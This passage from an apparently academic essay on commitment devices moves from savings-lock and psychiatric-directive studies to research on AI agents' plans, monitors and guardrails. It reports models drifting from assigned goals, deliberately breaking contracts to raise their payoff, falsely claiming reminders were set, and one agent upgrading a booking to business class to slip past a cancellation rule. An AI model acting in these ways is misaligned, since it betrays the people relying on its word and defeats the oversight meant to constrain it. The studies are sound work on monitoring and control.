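| Trouble among those who accepted | 55% defaulted and paid a penalty | 79% made no deposit after the first |

Required deposits therefore raised average savings about four times as much as a lock did. But most clients whose accounts required deposits broke their contracts, for which the penalty was 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. John doubts that bad luck explains this, because unexpected expenses would have interrupted people at various points, and almost all clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed their plan. A more likely explanation is that the penalties were too small, since 80% of clients had chosen the lowest one the bank allowed.

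The present-biased agent from earlier shows how this can happen. On day 1 it values the later 100 at 50, so only an immediate penalty above 10 will stop it from taking the 60. Suppose it underestimates its bias and expects to value the 100 at 55. It will think a penalty of 6 is enough, because taking the 60 would then leave it with 54. When day 1 comes, it prefers 54 to 50, so it takes the 60 and pays the penalty, which leaves it 6 worse off than it would have been without the contract.

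In John's model, any amount of overconfidence leads people to choose a contract too weak to hold them. People who fully understand their bias can see that a weak contract will fail, so they either turn it down or choose a stronger one. Consistent with this, clients who seemed more aware of their present bias were less likely to accept the account with required deposits, and less likely to default if they did accept.

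Signing up for a commitment contract may not show that a person knows they need one. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members contracts that penalised them for going too rarely, and others that penalised them for going too often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, which has no obvious use for someone who wants help with exercising more. Accepting a contract also had little connection with separate measures of how present-biased people were, or thought they were.

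Carrera and colleagues attribute much of the demand to mistakes, including random errors in judging what a contract is worth. The contracts for more visits did increase attendance, so a device can change behaviour even when many people chose it for poor reasons. But they were not necessarily better off, since some paid penalties and got nothing in return. Kaur's data-entry workers may be an exception, because they had two weeks of training and then many chances to learn from experience.

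A trial in Malawi suggests that a gentler commitment device can sometimes work better. In *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (2025), Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues offered men at high risk of HIV either a testing appointment or a contract in which they staked money on getting tested. The appointments raised testing rates, while many of the men who staked money lost it. A man who misjudges whether he will get tested loses no money directly by missing an appointment.

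How much a person can lose from a mistaken commitment depends on the terms for leaving it. A client who defaults on regular deposits loses up to 300 pesos and is then free, but there is no such limit for a client whose savings are locked until they reach a target balance. In the Green Bank experiment, only six of the 62 clients who had chosen a target balance reached it within a year. John notes that if clients with this kind of lock stop saving, their money may stay stuck until the bank's fees for inactive accounts use it up.

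### Directives for a future illness

A psychiatric Ulysses contract is usually a self-binding directive. Like other advance directives, it records how a person wants to be treated if they become too ill to decide. But in a self-binding directive, the person also asks clinicians to go ahead with the treatment despite any refusal at the time. These directives are most useful for conditions that come in episodes, such as bipolar disorder, because people who have had several episodes often know how the next one will start.

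Suppose a woman's manic episodes begin with several nights of little sleep, followed by heavy spending. While she is well, she and her psychiatrist write down these warning signs, the treatment she wants when they appear, how long it may last and whom to contact. When the next episode starts, she will probably feel better than ever and refuse help. Someone then has to notice the signs, and a clinician has to decide whether they match the directive and whether she is still able to make her own decision about treatment. A judge may also have to approve compulsory treatment. Unlike the bank's lock, which worked automatically, her directive can fail at any of these steps.

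The Netherlands has had a specific legal provision for such directives since 2008, and its Compulsory Mental Health Care Act has covered them since 2020. The patient draws up the directive with the clinician responsible for their care, while the patient can reasonably weigh their own interests. It describes the circumstances that should lead to compulsory care, and the kind and duration of that care. If the patient resists when those circumstances arise, a court must grant permission, because the directive does not itself authorise anyone to use force.

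In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 82% of 565 people who reported having bipolar disorder favoured self-binding directives. Most supporters said that illness distorts their thinking in a way they can recognise when well. About 12% were opposed, some for practical reasons and others because they thought that their wishes when ill were valid too, or that the directives might violate human rights. The respondents were volunteers giving an opinion, so their answers do not show how people feel after clinicians have used a directive against their protests.

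### Which self has authority

The usual defence of a self-binding directive rests on mental capacity, meaning the ability to understand and weigh a decision. If illness has removed the woman's capacity, her refusal lacks its normal authority, so others should follow the last decision she made while well. On this view, her earlier wishes prevail because she was competent when she formed them, not because they came first.

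Capacity is a less helpful test early in an episode, when treatment could prevent the most harm. The woman may be sleeping little and planning to spend her savings, yet still understand her options well enough to pass the legal test. She may already have lost the money by the time she fails it, but if clinicians act sooner, they override a competent adult's refusal, which doctors otherwise have to respect.

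Other cases involve no illness. Schelling discussed a woman who, before childbirth, asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic even if she later begs for it, and then asks for it during labour. Pain may be clouding her judgement, or she may now know how bad the pain is, which she could only guess before. If the second description is right, she is not being dynamically inconsistent, because she has learned something her plan did not take into account.

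A better reason to follow the earlier wishes may be that the person keeps returning to them. Someone with bipolar disorder may want treatment before each episode, refuse it during the episode, and be glad of it afterwards. The refusal is a recurring exception to a lasting preference, and the person has had the chance to learn from earlier episodes. The savers who left their money in place after the locks expired gave similar but weaker support to their earlier decision. Most of the clients who defaulted in John's experiment gave no such support. When John later let them pre-order the same account for a second round, their responses suggested that many had signed up by mistake.

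A person's approval after treatment cannot justify the first use of a directive, since nobody yet knows how the person will feel afterwards. That approval may also partly reflect a wish to make sense of what happened, and it does not erase the distress of being held against one's will. These are reasons to limit how long a directive can bind and to let people revise it whenever they are well.

The hosting agent could not justify a lock on contract A in the same way, because it would still choose C over A once the company removed the lock.

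## Plans and promises that an agent only writes down

A self-binding directive, like a note in an agent's files, helps only if someone reads it at the right time and acts on it. If the company writes "keep contract A" in a file but installs no software to block a replacement, this advisory commitment can protect the company only by influencing the model that reads it.

At each step, the scaffold copies the note into the context, and the model produces its next output from the note and the rest of the context, including the broker's emails and the record of earlier steps. Training may lead the model to give more weight to some kinds of text, such as its developer's standing instructions. But the note and the broker's latest offer both reach the model as text in its context, and either can have more influence on the output. The agent can therefore act against its plan even when the plan's exact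 wording is in the context.

### Following a developer's plan

Some of the best evidence comes from agents that fix software bugs, because their developers often give them a standard plan and every action is recorded. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plan to Action* that several scaffolds for these agents, including SWE-agent, OpenHands and Trae, put much the same plan in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. The agent is supposed to navigate the code to find the bug, reproduce the bug with a new test that fails, patch the code, and then validate the patch with further tests, but the scaffold does not enforce these steps.

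Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent to see how far agents follow the plan. They used four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most runs used 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bug reports. The experiment had eight settings.

| Setting | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| Standard | None |
| No plan | Removes the whole plan |
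| No reproduction | Removes the reproduction phase |
| No validation | Removes the validation phase |
| Existing tests | Adds runs of the project's own tests at the start and end |
| Summary | Adds a summary of the changes before submission |
| Reordered | Puts the patch before reproduction |
| Reminder | Repeats the standard plan every five steps |

A program labelled each action with the phase it belonged to, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators. Each run then received three scores between 0 and 1. Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at least once. Order is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that appear in the plan or the run, so it falls when the agent does something outside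 the plan. The overall score is

(coverage × order × fidelity)<sup>1/3</sup>.

In one run, for example, the agent went through all four phases but tried to reproduce the bug before it looked through the code. Three of the four phases were in sequence, so its order score was 0.75. If it did nothing outside the plan, its overall score was about 0.91. Another agent went straight from navigation to a patch and submitted it. It scored 0.5 for both coverage and order, so its overall score was at most 0.63. Neither agent fixed its bug. The score measures only the form of a run, so an agent that writes a useless test still gets credit for reproduction.

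The models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added others, such as running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing to the plan but often skipped phases, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction when the bug was easy and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan more closely than unsuccessful ones. The other two models showed no significant link, though GPT-5 mini's unsuccessful runs tended to follow the plan more closely, as one would expect from an agent that follows the full plan mainly on hard bugs.

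### When the plan is missing or wrong

When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs, with a small drop for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small and a larger one for the two DeepSeek models. But the agents still followed much of the plan even without it, presumably because they had learned a similar workflow in training. Some apparent compliance is therefore just what the agent would have done anyway, so measuring the effect of a written plan requires comparing runs with and without it.

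One such comparison shows that the plan's text matters. When given a plan that omitted reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small tried to reproduce bugs less often than with no plan, and they fixed fewer bugs as a result.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan is worse than no plan, but this holds better for some models than for others. GPT-5 mini did much worse without a validation phase, which normally lets it catch and correct bad patches, while DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest losses, but many of them came from writing its tool requests as ordinary text, which the scaffold could not run. This happened in 349 runs without the reproduction phase, and in 413 runs where the only change was a harmless request for a summary at the end. A small change to a plan can therefore disrupt a model for reasons that have little to do with the plan's quality.

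Following a good plan can also cause an agent to fail. Each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs only when it worked without the plan. Chance explains many of these, since the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, but between 4 and 16 per model remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for this. In the cases they inspected, the agent followed the plan, wrote a faulty test, and then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, although it may have seen the solution in training.

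One advantage of an advisory plan is that the agent can ignore bad advice. When the plan put patching before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first, which is usually the better order. Enforcing the plan would have prevented this.

Reminders had the most consistent benefit. Repeating the standard plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs, although compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reminders brought agents back from irrelevant tasks such as exploring unrelated directories. The compliance score would not reflect this improvement, because it counts any reading of files as navigation. For the hosting agent, this suggests that the company should repeat "keep contract A" in the context every few steps instead of mentioning it only at the start.

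### Following a plan of one's own

SWE-agent's plan comes from its developers. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) examines plans that models write for themselves, which are closer to a person's resolutions. Each model chose a style of planning, wrote a plan for the task, and then received the plan as text while it worked in the usual loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result. It was free to depart from the plan at any step. A program counted a run as faithful only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, though it could take extra actions in between.

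| Set of tasks | Kind of task | Faithful runs, range across three models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 12–25% |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a simulated home | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web | Using websites | 28–45% |
| WebArena | Using websites | 42–68% |

Agents were least likely to keep to long plans. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 84.5% of its shortest plans but only 24.7% of those with more than ten steps. This drop could occur even if the agent was just as likely to keep to late steps as early ones. With a 90% chance of keeping to each step, an agent would complete 66% of four-step plans and 35% of ten-step plans.

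The figures also overstate how often agents were dynamically inconsistent. If an agent plans to take a cup from a cupboard but finds the cupboard empty, it has learned something unexpected and has good reason to change its plan and look elsewhere. The program would still count the run as unfaithful if the agent skipped a declared step as a result.

When software, rather than the model, carried out the chosen style of plan, average success on ALFWorld nearly doubled, from 0.48 to 0.92. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.44. Some of the ALFWorld gain may come from extra attempts, because the style that worked best there tries several plans and keeps the most promising result. On every set of tasks, each model would have done better with one fixed style throughout than with its own choices, so even an agent that carries out its plans faithfully may have picked the wrong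 kind of plan.

### Losing sight of the goal

An agent can also depart from its goal, which is harder to detect than a skipped step. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this goal drift by asking models to manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent one of two goals, which conflicted in the simulation: to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news stories and emails from the fund's stakeholders that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, but none told it to change its own.

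The drift score compares the agent's purchases with those it makes without such pressure. If the agent spends 80% of its budget on stocks that suit its goal without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested two versions of Claude 3.5 and two of GPT-4o. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. All four models drifted much less when the prompt also called the assigned goal their "one and only goal" and told them to ignore the other goal. In the hardest setting, the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

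In another experiment, the system prompt told the agent to pursue the second goal temporarily as a means to the first, then switch back. The longer the agent spent on the temporary goal, the further it drifted from the first one afterwards. Arike and colleagues link drift to agents' tendency to continue patterns in their context, which grows as the context gets longer. A long record of actions that served a different goal can then weaken the influence of the line that states the original one.

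Newer models are much better at resisting direct pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation mostly with models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 steps, except in the older GPT-4o mini. They then had each newer model continue for ten more steps from a record in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, with the original goal still in the system prompt.

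Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both kept to their goal on their own, now inherited the drift and usually made it worse. Models that reason at length before they act did better, but the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often identified the right goal without fully returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. Only GPT-5.1 also recovered consistently in a harder test, where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 steps on a temporary goal.

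Much of the drift in the harder test came from models that spent new money on the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Some of this might be a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction. GPT-5 mini, for example, recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the agent had to use its entire budget, including stocks it already held. But the prompt in the harder test did state this, and most models still did not sell.

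An agent's own record can have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions instead, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits, while the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude switched.

These results suggest that storing more of an agent's history does not always protect it. The log of refused options helps the hosting agent because it supplies facts for a rule the agent is assumed to follow. A full transcript also contains examples of behaviour, which an agent may copy. If an earlier agent accepted the broker's first two offers, its successor may read "keep contract A" at the top of the context and still accept the third. If the company later changes the note to "switch to contract B", a long record of refusing B may keep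 the agent from switching.

A model can follow the system prompt when a user message contradicts it and still adopt another model's drift. To check whether models that prioritize the system prompt also resist drift, Menon and colleagues added a user message that directly contradicted the system goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system goal every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it had readily adopted the drift of GPT-4o mini. Each test used only ten runs per model, and a smaller experiment with a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the task.

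### Promises with no later step

In all of these studies, the agent gets a chance to carry out its plan. But suppose the hosting agent tells the company, "I'll check next month whether B has become cheaper." If nothing starts the agent next month, it will never get to choose whether to keep its promise, and a decision tree would have no node for that choice.

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn that nothing in the agent's tools or surrounding software can carry out. One can identify it as soon as the agent makes it. They distinguish it from two related failures.

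| Failure | What the agent tells the user | What the software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Empty commitment | "I'll remind you tomorrow" | It has no way to start the agent tomorrow |
| Unanchored promise | "I'll remind you tomorrow" | It has a scheduler, but the agent does not call it |
| False claim | "Reminder set" | No tool call has set a reminder |

Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests that invite such promises, such as asking for a reminder or a later phone call. Four open-weight models, each with 8 to 14 billion parameters, first received no tools and no information about when they would run. They failed in 45.9% of responses, mostly by making empty commitments. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%. It usually told users that it could not do what they asked, or explained how they could do it themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the responses, including its own,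 so its result should be treated with some caution.

The figure for the smaller models is probably too high. People who checked a sample found that the automatic judge often misclassified honest refusals and clarifying questions as empty promises. If all these disputed cases were harmless, the failure rate would still be at least 31.5%. Also, about half of the requests came from templates written for the study, and these requests led to more failures than those from an existing collection of voice-assistant commands.

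Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the smaller models. They told each model when it could run and what it could remember, instructed it to call the right tool or decline, and used a checker to flag bad replies for the model to rewrite. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
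| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct the model | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Facts alone helped when the only honest answer was a refusal. When a scheduler was available, the model also had to call it, and none of the remedies reliably got it to do so. The checker, for example, led the model to withdraw its promise without setting the reminder. A user who learns that the promise was withdrawn can at least make other arrangements.

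To anchor its promise, the hosting agent would add a scheduler entry that starts the agent again next month with the line "check the price of B". This creates the missing later step. But the agent can still ignore the line when it appears, and the entry helps only if the agent entered the right date and task, which the study did not check.

### Contracts that pay to break

A promise to another party raises a further problem, because an agent can profit by breaking it. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, built a simulation called ContractSim to study this. A customer and a supplier first negotiate a contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over 11 weeks, with the customer paying in odd weeks and the supplier delivering in even ones. Most of the experiments involve catering, but a version in which a start-up buys AI services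 such as model hosting gave similar results.

Each model receives the contract as text in its prompt. The simulation has no court, no refunds and no renegotiation, and a customer can pay nothing. To study how models carry out contracts separately from how they negotiate them, Sajja and colleagues gave 180 ready-made contracts to Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. The main tests paired each model with a program that keeps its side of the contract until it detects a breach by the model.

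The models broke the contract first in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often as a customer, typically by withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods. Its average payoff was 366, compared with 344 for a program that kept the contract. Among suppliers, the rate ranged from 16% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 42% for Claude Opus 5.

Breaches remained common even when contracts were easy to fulfil, so difficulty does not explain them. According to a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' were deliberate. The prompt told each model to maximise its own payoff, and the models stuck to that goal at the expense of the contract. Goal drift therefore seems a poor description of the breaches, at least for the customers. The models might behave differently if the prompt gave some weight to honesty.

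### An argument for keeping one's word

Sajja and colleagues argue that a resolute agent could have reason to keep a contract even if nothing enforces it, because others will not sign with an agent they expect to cheat. In their simplest model, one party decides whether to accept a contract, and the other then either complies with it or exploits it. Suppose the hosting agent has drafted a contract and the provider must decide whether to sign. The payoffs below are illustrative.

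| Outcome | Agent's payoff | Provider's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The provider does not sign | 0 | 0 |
| The provider signs and the agent complies | 10 | 10 |
| The provider signs and the agent cheats badly | 15 | −5 |
| The provider signs and the agent cheats slightly | 12 | 8 |

We leave slight cheating aside for now. Once the provider has signed, the agent gains more by cheating than by complying. A provider that foresees this will refuse, and both will get nothing. A resolute agent instead chooses its plan before the provider decides, and then carries it out. If the provider knows the plan, it will refuse an agent that plans to cheat and sign with one that plans to comply. The agent therefore does best by planning to comply, which gives both parties 10.

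The theorem assumes that both parties prefer a kept contract to none, that the provider prefers no contract to being cheated, and that the provider knows the agent's plan before it signs. Slight cheating violates the second assumption. A provider that expects 8 will still sign, so the agent's best plan is to cheat slightly and collect 12. Sajja and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The limit could apply to a withheld final payment, if the payment is small enough that the supplier still gains from the contract overall.

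In a second theorem, the other party can also cheat. The resolute agent's best plan is then to comply as long as the other party does. This discourages the other party from cheating early in the contract, but near the end the agent has little left to withhold in response.

Repeated dealings can also discourage small breaches. Suppose the parties expect to sign similar contracts indefinitely, every breach comes to light, and any breach ends the relationship. If each future contract counts for a fraction *δ* of the one before, the agent gets 10/(1 − *δ*) by always complying and at most 15 by cheating now, so it does better to comply whenever *δ* is above one-third. It then needs no resolve to comply, because complying serves its interests at every step.

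Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice applies here in the same form, and the theorem about resolute agents does not answer it. Getting the provider's signature gave the agent a good reason to adopt its plan, but once it has the signature, that reason is gone and it would gain by cheating. Sajja and colleagues assume that an agent can be relied on to carry out whatever plan it chooses, and show which plan it should then choose. The case resembles Kavka's toxin puzzle, where the reward also depends on what someone intends beforehand.

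Software might meet the third assumption more easily than people do. Sajja and colleagues suggest that one AI agent could simulate another to predict its behavior. Reading the agent's notes would be less informative, since all the models in ContractSim had the contract in their prompts and often broke it. But their breaches are not evidence against the theorem, because the programs they dealt with could not inspect a model's plan and refuse to sign.

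Sajja and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt. In one, they told the model not to be the first to break the contract and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. In another, they told it that it was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts. Such instructions cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both, customers' payoffs fell towards those of the contract-keeping program, as one would expect if their advantage had come from cheating. Suppliers' payoffs fell well below the program's, perhaps because they became too cautious and bought more ingredients than they needed.

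### What an obeyed note resembles

Suppose the hosting agent reads the note "keep contract A" and turns down C. Whether this is resolute choice, and of which kind, depends partly on how we identify the agent's preferences. If its preference is whatever its selection rule returns at that moment, the note has changed its preference. This resembles McClennen's account, in which an agent revises its preferences when it adopts a plan. But the change lasts only while the note is in the context, so the agent will choose C again if the company deletes the file.

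One could instead treat what the agent chooses without the note as its real preference. The agent then still prefers C and acts against that preference, as in the account Gustafsson attributes to Gauthier. On a third reading, training has made the model favour following instructions, so it compares "A, as instructed" with "C, against instructions". This resembles the account based on a preference for being steadfast. All three readings predict the same refusal.

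The constraint account fits these studies badly, because it holds that an agent with a plan can no longer depart from it, and the models often did. Some of Liu and colleagues' findings seem closer to the view that an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to do otherwise. Devstral-small, for example, followed the standard plan closely but overrode the reordered one, which conflicted with its usual way of working. However, that way of working is a habit learned in training and may not be a preference.

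None of these studies set out to measure preferences. Arike and colleagues say they make no claims about their agents' internal states. A drift score of 0.2 could come from a changed goal, a misread prompt or a tendency to repeat earlier actions. In ContractSim, the prompt sets the payoffs, so a breach shows that a model pursued the payoff it was given but doesn't show what it would rank highest without one.

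Even perfect compliance with the note would not show whether an agent's preferences are cyclic. An agent with cyclic preferences and an agent that likes A best could both read the note and keep A throughout the broker's offers. To tell them apart, the company would have to remove the note and ask each agent to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A.

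## Plans that software enforces on an agent

An enforced commitment, unlike the note "keep contract A", does not rely on the model to follow it. But someone has to state the rule precisely enough for a program to apply it, and the agent needs an alternative when the program blocks an action.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deals with both problems. The model writes a plan, software verifies it before the agent acts, and a monitor then checks every tool call.

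### From a policy document to a verified plan

The process starts with a written policy, such as an airline's rules on cancellations. A language model translates the policy and the descriptions of the agent's tools into formal specifications. People correct the translation, then go through the policy clause by clause to make sure every enforceable rule about changing data has a formula. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

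Some specifications concern a single call. A payment tool, for example, may require a positive amount. Others relate one call to another. Before cancelling a reservation, the airline's agent must confirm that none of the flights has already taken place:

∀*c* : Cancel. ∃*c*′ : NoFlown. *c*′ ≺ *c* ∧ *c*′.id = *c*.id ∧ *c*′.result = true.

In words, every call *c* to the cancellation tool needs an earlier call *c*′ to the tool that looks for past flights. The earlier call must have checked the same reservation and found none.

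For each request, the model writes a plan of states and transitions. A state is a stage of the procedure, and a transition moves the agent to another state, usually by calling a tool. A transition can have a guard, which is a condition that must hold before the agent may take that transition. The model can also insert ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds.

Without running any tools, a program then checks that every call in the plan will have valid inputs, that the agent cannot get stuck partway, and that every possible path obeys the policy. If the plan fails a check, the model receives a diagnosis and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. If no version passes, the agent uses the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor to catch violations.

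### A booking made 26 hours ago

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and the policy allows this only within 24 hours of booking. The model first plans to look up the reservation, work out how long ago the customer booked, then cancel if it was within the past 24 hours and decline otherwise. This plan applies the time limit correctly but never checks for past flights. The verifier finds a path to cancellation without that check and rejects the plan, so the model adds the missing step.

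The verifier also checks whether the guards cover every case. "At most 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours" together cover every case. If the second guard were "more than 30 hours", a booking made 26 hours ago would satisfy neither guard and the agent would have no next step, so the verifier would reject the plan.

The agent now carries out the corrected plan. It looks up the reservation, finds no past flights, and learns that the customer booked 26 hours ago. The software shows the model a list of the plan's remaining steps and shortens the list as results arrive. The booking's age rules out cancelling, so the only step left on the list is to decline the request.

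If the model requests the cancellation anyway, the monitor adds the proposed call to the record of past calls and checks the extended record against the rules. The call breaks the 24-hour rule, so the monitor blocks it and gives the model the reason.

The airline's full policy also allows cancellation for other reasons, such as holding a business-class ticket. In a test without guardrails, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this an unintended workaround. Their monitor would have required the check for past flights first. But the formula they list for cancellations accepts any business-class reservation, so it appears to allow the workaround. If the formulas do not capture the policy's purpose, an agent can satisfy all of them and still defeat that purpose.

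### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a collection of long jobs such as editing documents and managing files. They compared it with an agent that had no guardrails and with three other systems. Of these, NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each action, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check explicit rules. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without a violation. The table gives the best alternative's success rate, followed by SOTERIA's.

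| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

SOTERIA's success rate was on average 1.7 times that of the best alternative. Its conformance rate was 100%, meaning that its agents completed or abandoned every task without a violation. No alternative's conformance rate exceeded 93% with any model on any set of tasks.

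The conformance figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the experiment counted violations using the same formulas that the monitor enforced. He et al. also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. The success rates are more informative, but most come from a single attempt at each task. When GPT-5.4-mini repeated the airline tasks five times, with only three chances to repair each plan, the average success rate was 50.8% with SOTERIA and 48.0% with AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

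Enforcement can also prevent an agent from finishing its tasks. Without guardrails, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks, but broke a rule in more than half of those. With SOTERIA, it completed 18.6%. In many of the violations, the agent wrote a file without reading it first or checking it afterwards, so whether enforcement was worth the lost completions depends on how much those precautions matter.

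### Why a blocked agent can be stranded

A monitor that only blocks actions can return the reason for a refused call, which is sometimes enough for the agent to correct its mistake. For example, if the monitor blocks an agent from cancelling a reservation because it hasn't looked for past flights, the agent can run that check and try again.

At other times the monitor blocks an action too late. Suppose the company is moving its website to a new provider and requires the agent to back up the site from the old provider before signing the new contract. The agent cancels the old contract first, which no rule forbids. It then tries to sign the new one, and the monitor blocks it because there is no backup. The agent can no longer make one, so it can't proceed and the website is offline. A verifier would have found the problem in the plan before the agent cancelled the old contract.

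Blocking also can't prevent omissions. If a rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it and the agent skips that step, the monitor has no forbidden call to block. SOTERIA's verifier checks in advance that every successful path through the plan includes the later step, and the monitor checks for unmet requirements when the task ends.

The experiments only partly isolate how much the plan helps. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 32% of the time with an unverified plan. Verifying the plan did not change that rate, sub-plans raised it to 38%, and the monitor raised it to 62%. He and colleagues did not test their monitor without a plan. AgentSpec, which has no plan, reached 36%, but it let more violations through, so the missing plan may not explain the whole difference.

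Claude Opus 4.6's results on the retail tasks are better evidence. Without guardrails, it made the required change to an order in 57% of the tasks that needed one. In 23 tasks it handed the customer over to a human, even though no monitor had blocked it. With SOTERIA, it always made a change when one was needed. Here the plan seems to have helped mainly by giving the model its next step.

### Enforcing the rules or the plan

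In SOTERIA's default mode, which produced these results, the software enforces the rules as commitments, but the plan is only advisory. The model sees the remaining steps and can choose any other call that breaks no rule. In strict mode, the software also enforces the plan. It accepts only calls that the plan provides for at the current state, and it runs only fully verified plans.

Suppose the customer who wants to cancel one reservation also asks about another. When the plan reaches the cancellation, the model tries to look up the second reservation first. The default mode allows this harmless lookup, but strict mode blocks it because the plan doesn't include it.

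Strict mode would stop the hosting agent from accepting C if its plan were only to renew A. But in conversations, SOTERIA has the model write a new plan at every turn, so this protection could end at the next turn. If no rule forbids replacing A, the model could answer the broker's next offer with a plan to accept C, and the verifier would approve it. A lasting commitment to A therefore has to be one of the rules, because the model cannot rewrite them.

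### Contracts that allow for recovery

Software does not need to block every lapse, because the agent can correct some of them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore separates hard constraints, which the agent must never break, from soft ones, which it may break if it recovers within a set number of steps. A contract lists both kinds of constraint, the conditions that must hold at the start, and the corrective actions for soft violations.

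The framework tracks an agent's drift, *D*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines the share of constraints the agent is breaking with how far its recent actions differ from those in a compliant session. The main theorem assumes that drift follows the equation

d*D* = (*α* − *γD*) d*t* + *σ* d*W*.

Here *α* is the rate at which the agent drifts on its own, *γ* is how strongly the contract pulls it back, and *σ* scales the random noise *W*. The theorem assumes that all three are positive constants, and that the initial drift has a finite mean square and is independent of the noise. Drift then settles around an average of *α*/*γ*, with variance *σ*²/(2*γ*).

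For an invented example, let *α* = 0.02, *γ* = 0.1 and *σ* = 0.03, with time measured in steps. Average drift settles at 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. By the theorem, the chance of exceeding the average by *η* is at most exp(−*γη*²/*σ*²). With *η* = 0.2, this means drift is above 0.4 at most 1.2% of the time. Doubling *γ* would halve the average to 0.1.

When recovery outpaces drift (*γ* > *α*), the average stays below 1, but this bound adds little because the score cannot exceed 1 anyway. The ratio *α*/*γ* is the useful quantity, and the theorem does not show that any particular contract makes it small. The theorem also assumes that enforcement pulls the agent back in proportion to its drift. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes the framework as an initial step and calls proving how well such contracts hold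 up when conditions change an open problem.

Bhardwaj tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models, which complied with 88–100% of the hard constraints. In these experiments, however, the software only logged hard violations. After a soft violation, it asked the model to try once more. Unlike the comparison group, the models with contracts also saw the rules in their prompts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of enforcement from that of written instructions.

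The paper's largest reported effect is that contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that the comparison group missed. A follow-up, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), cautions that the comparison group had no means of reporting such violations, so this result shows the value of having a detector at all.

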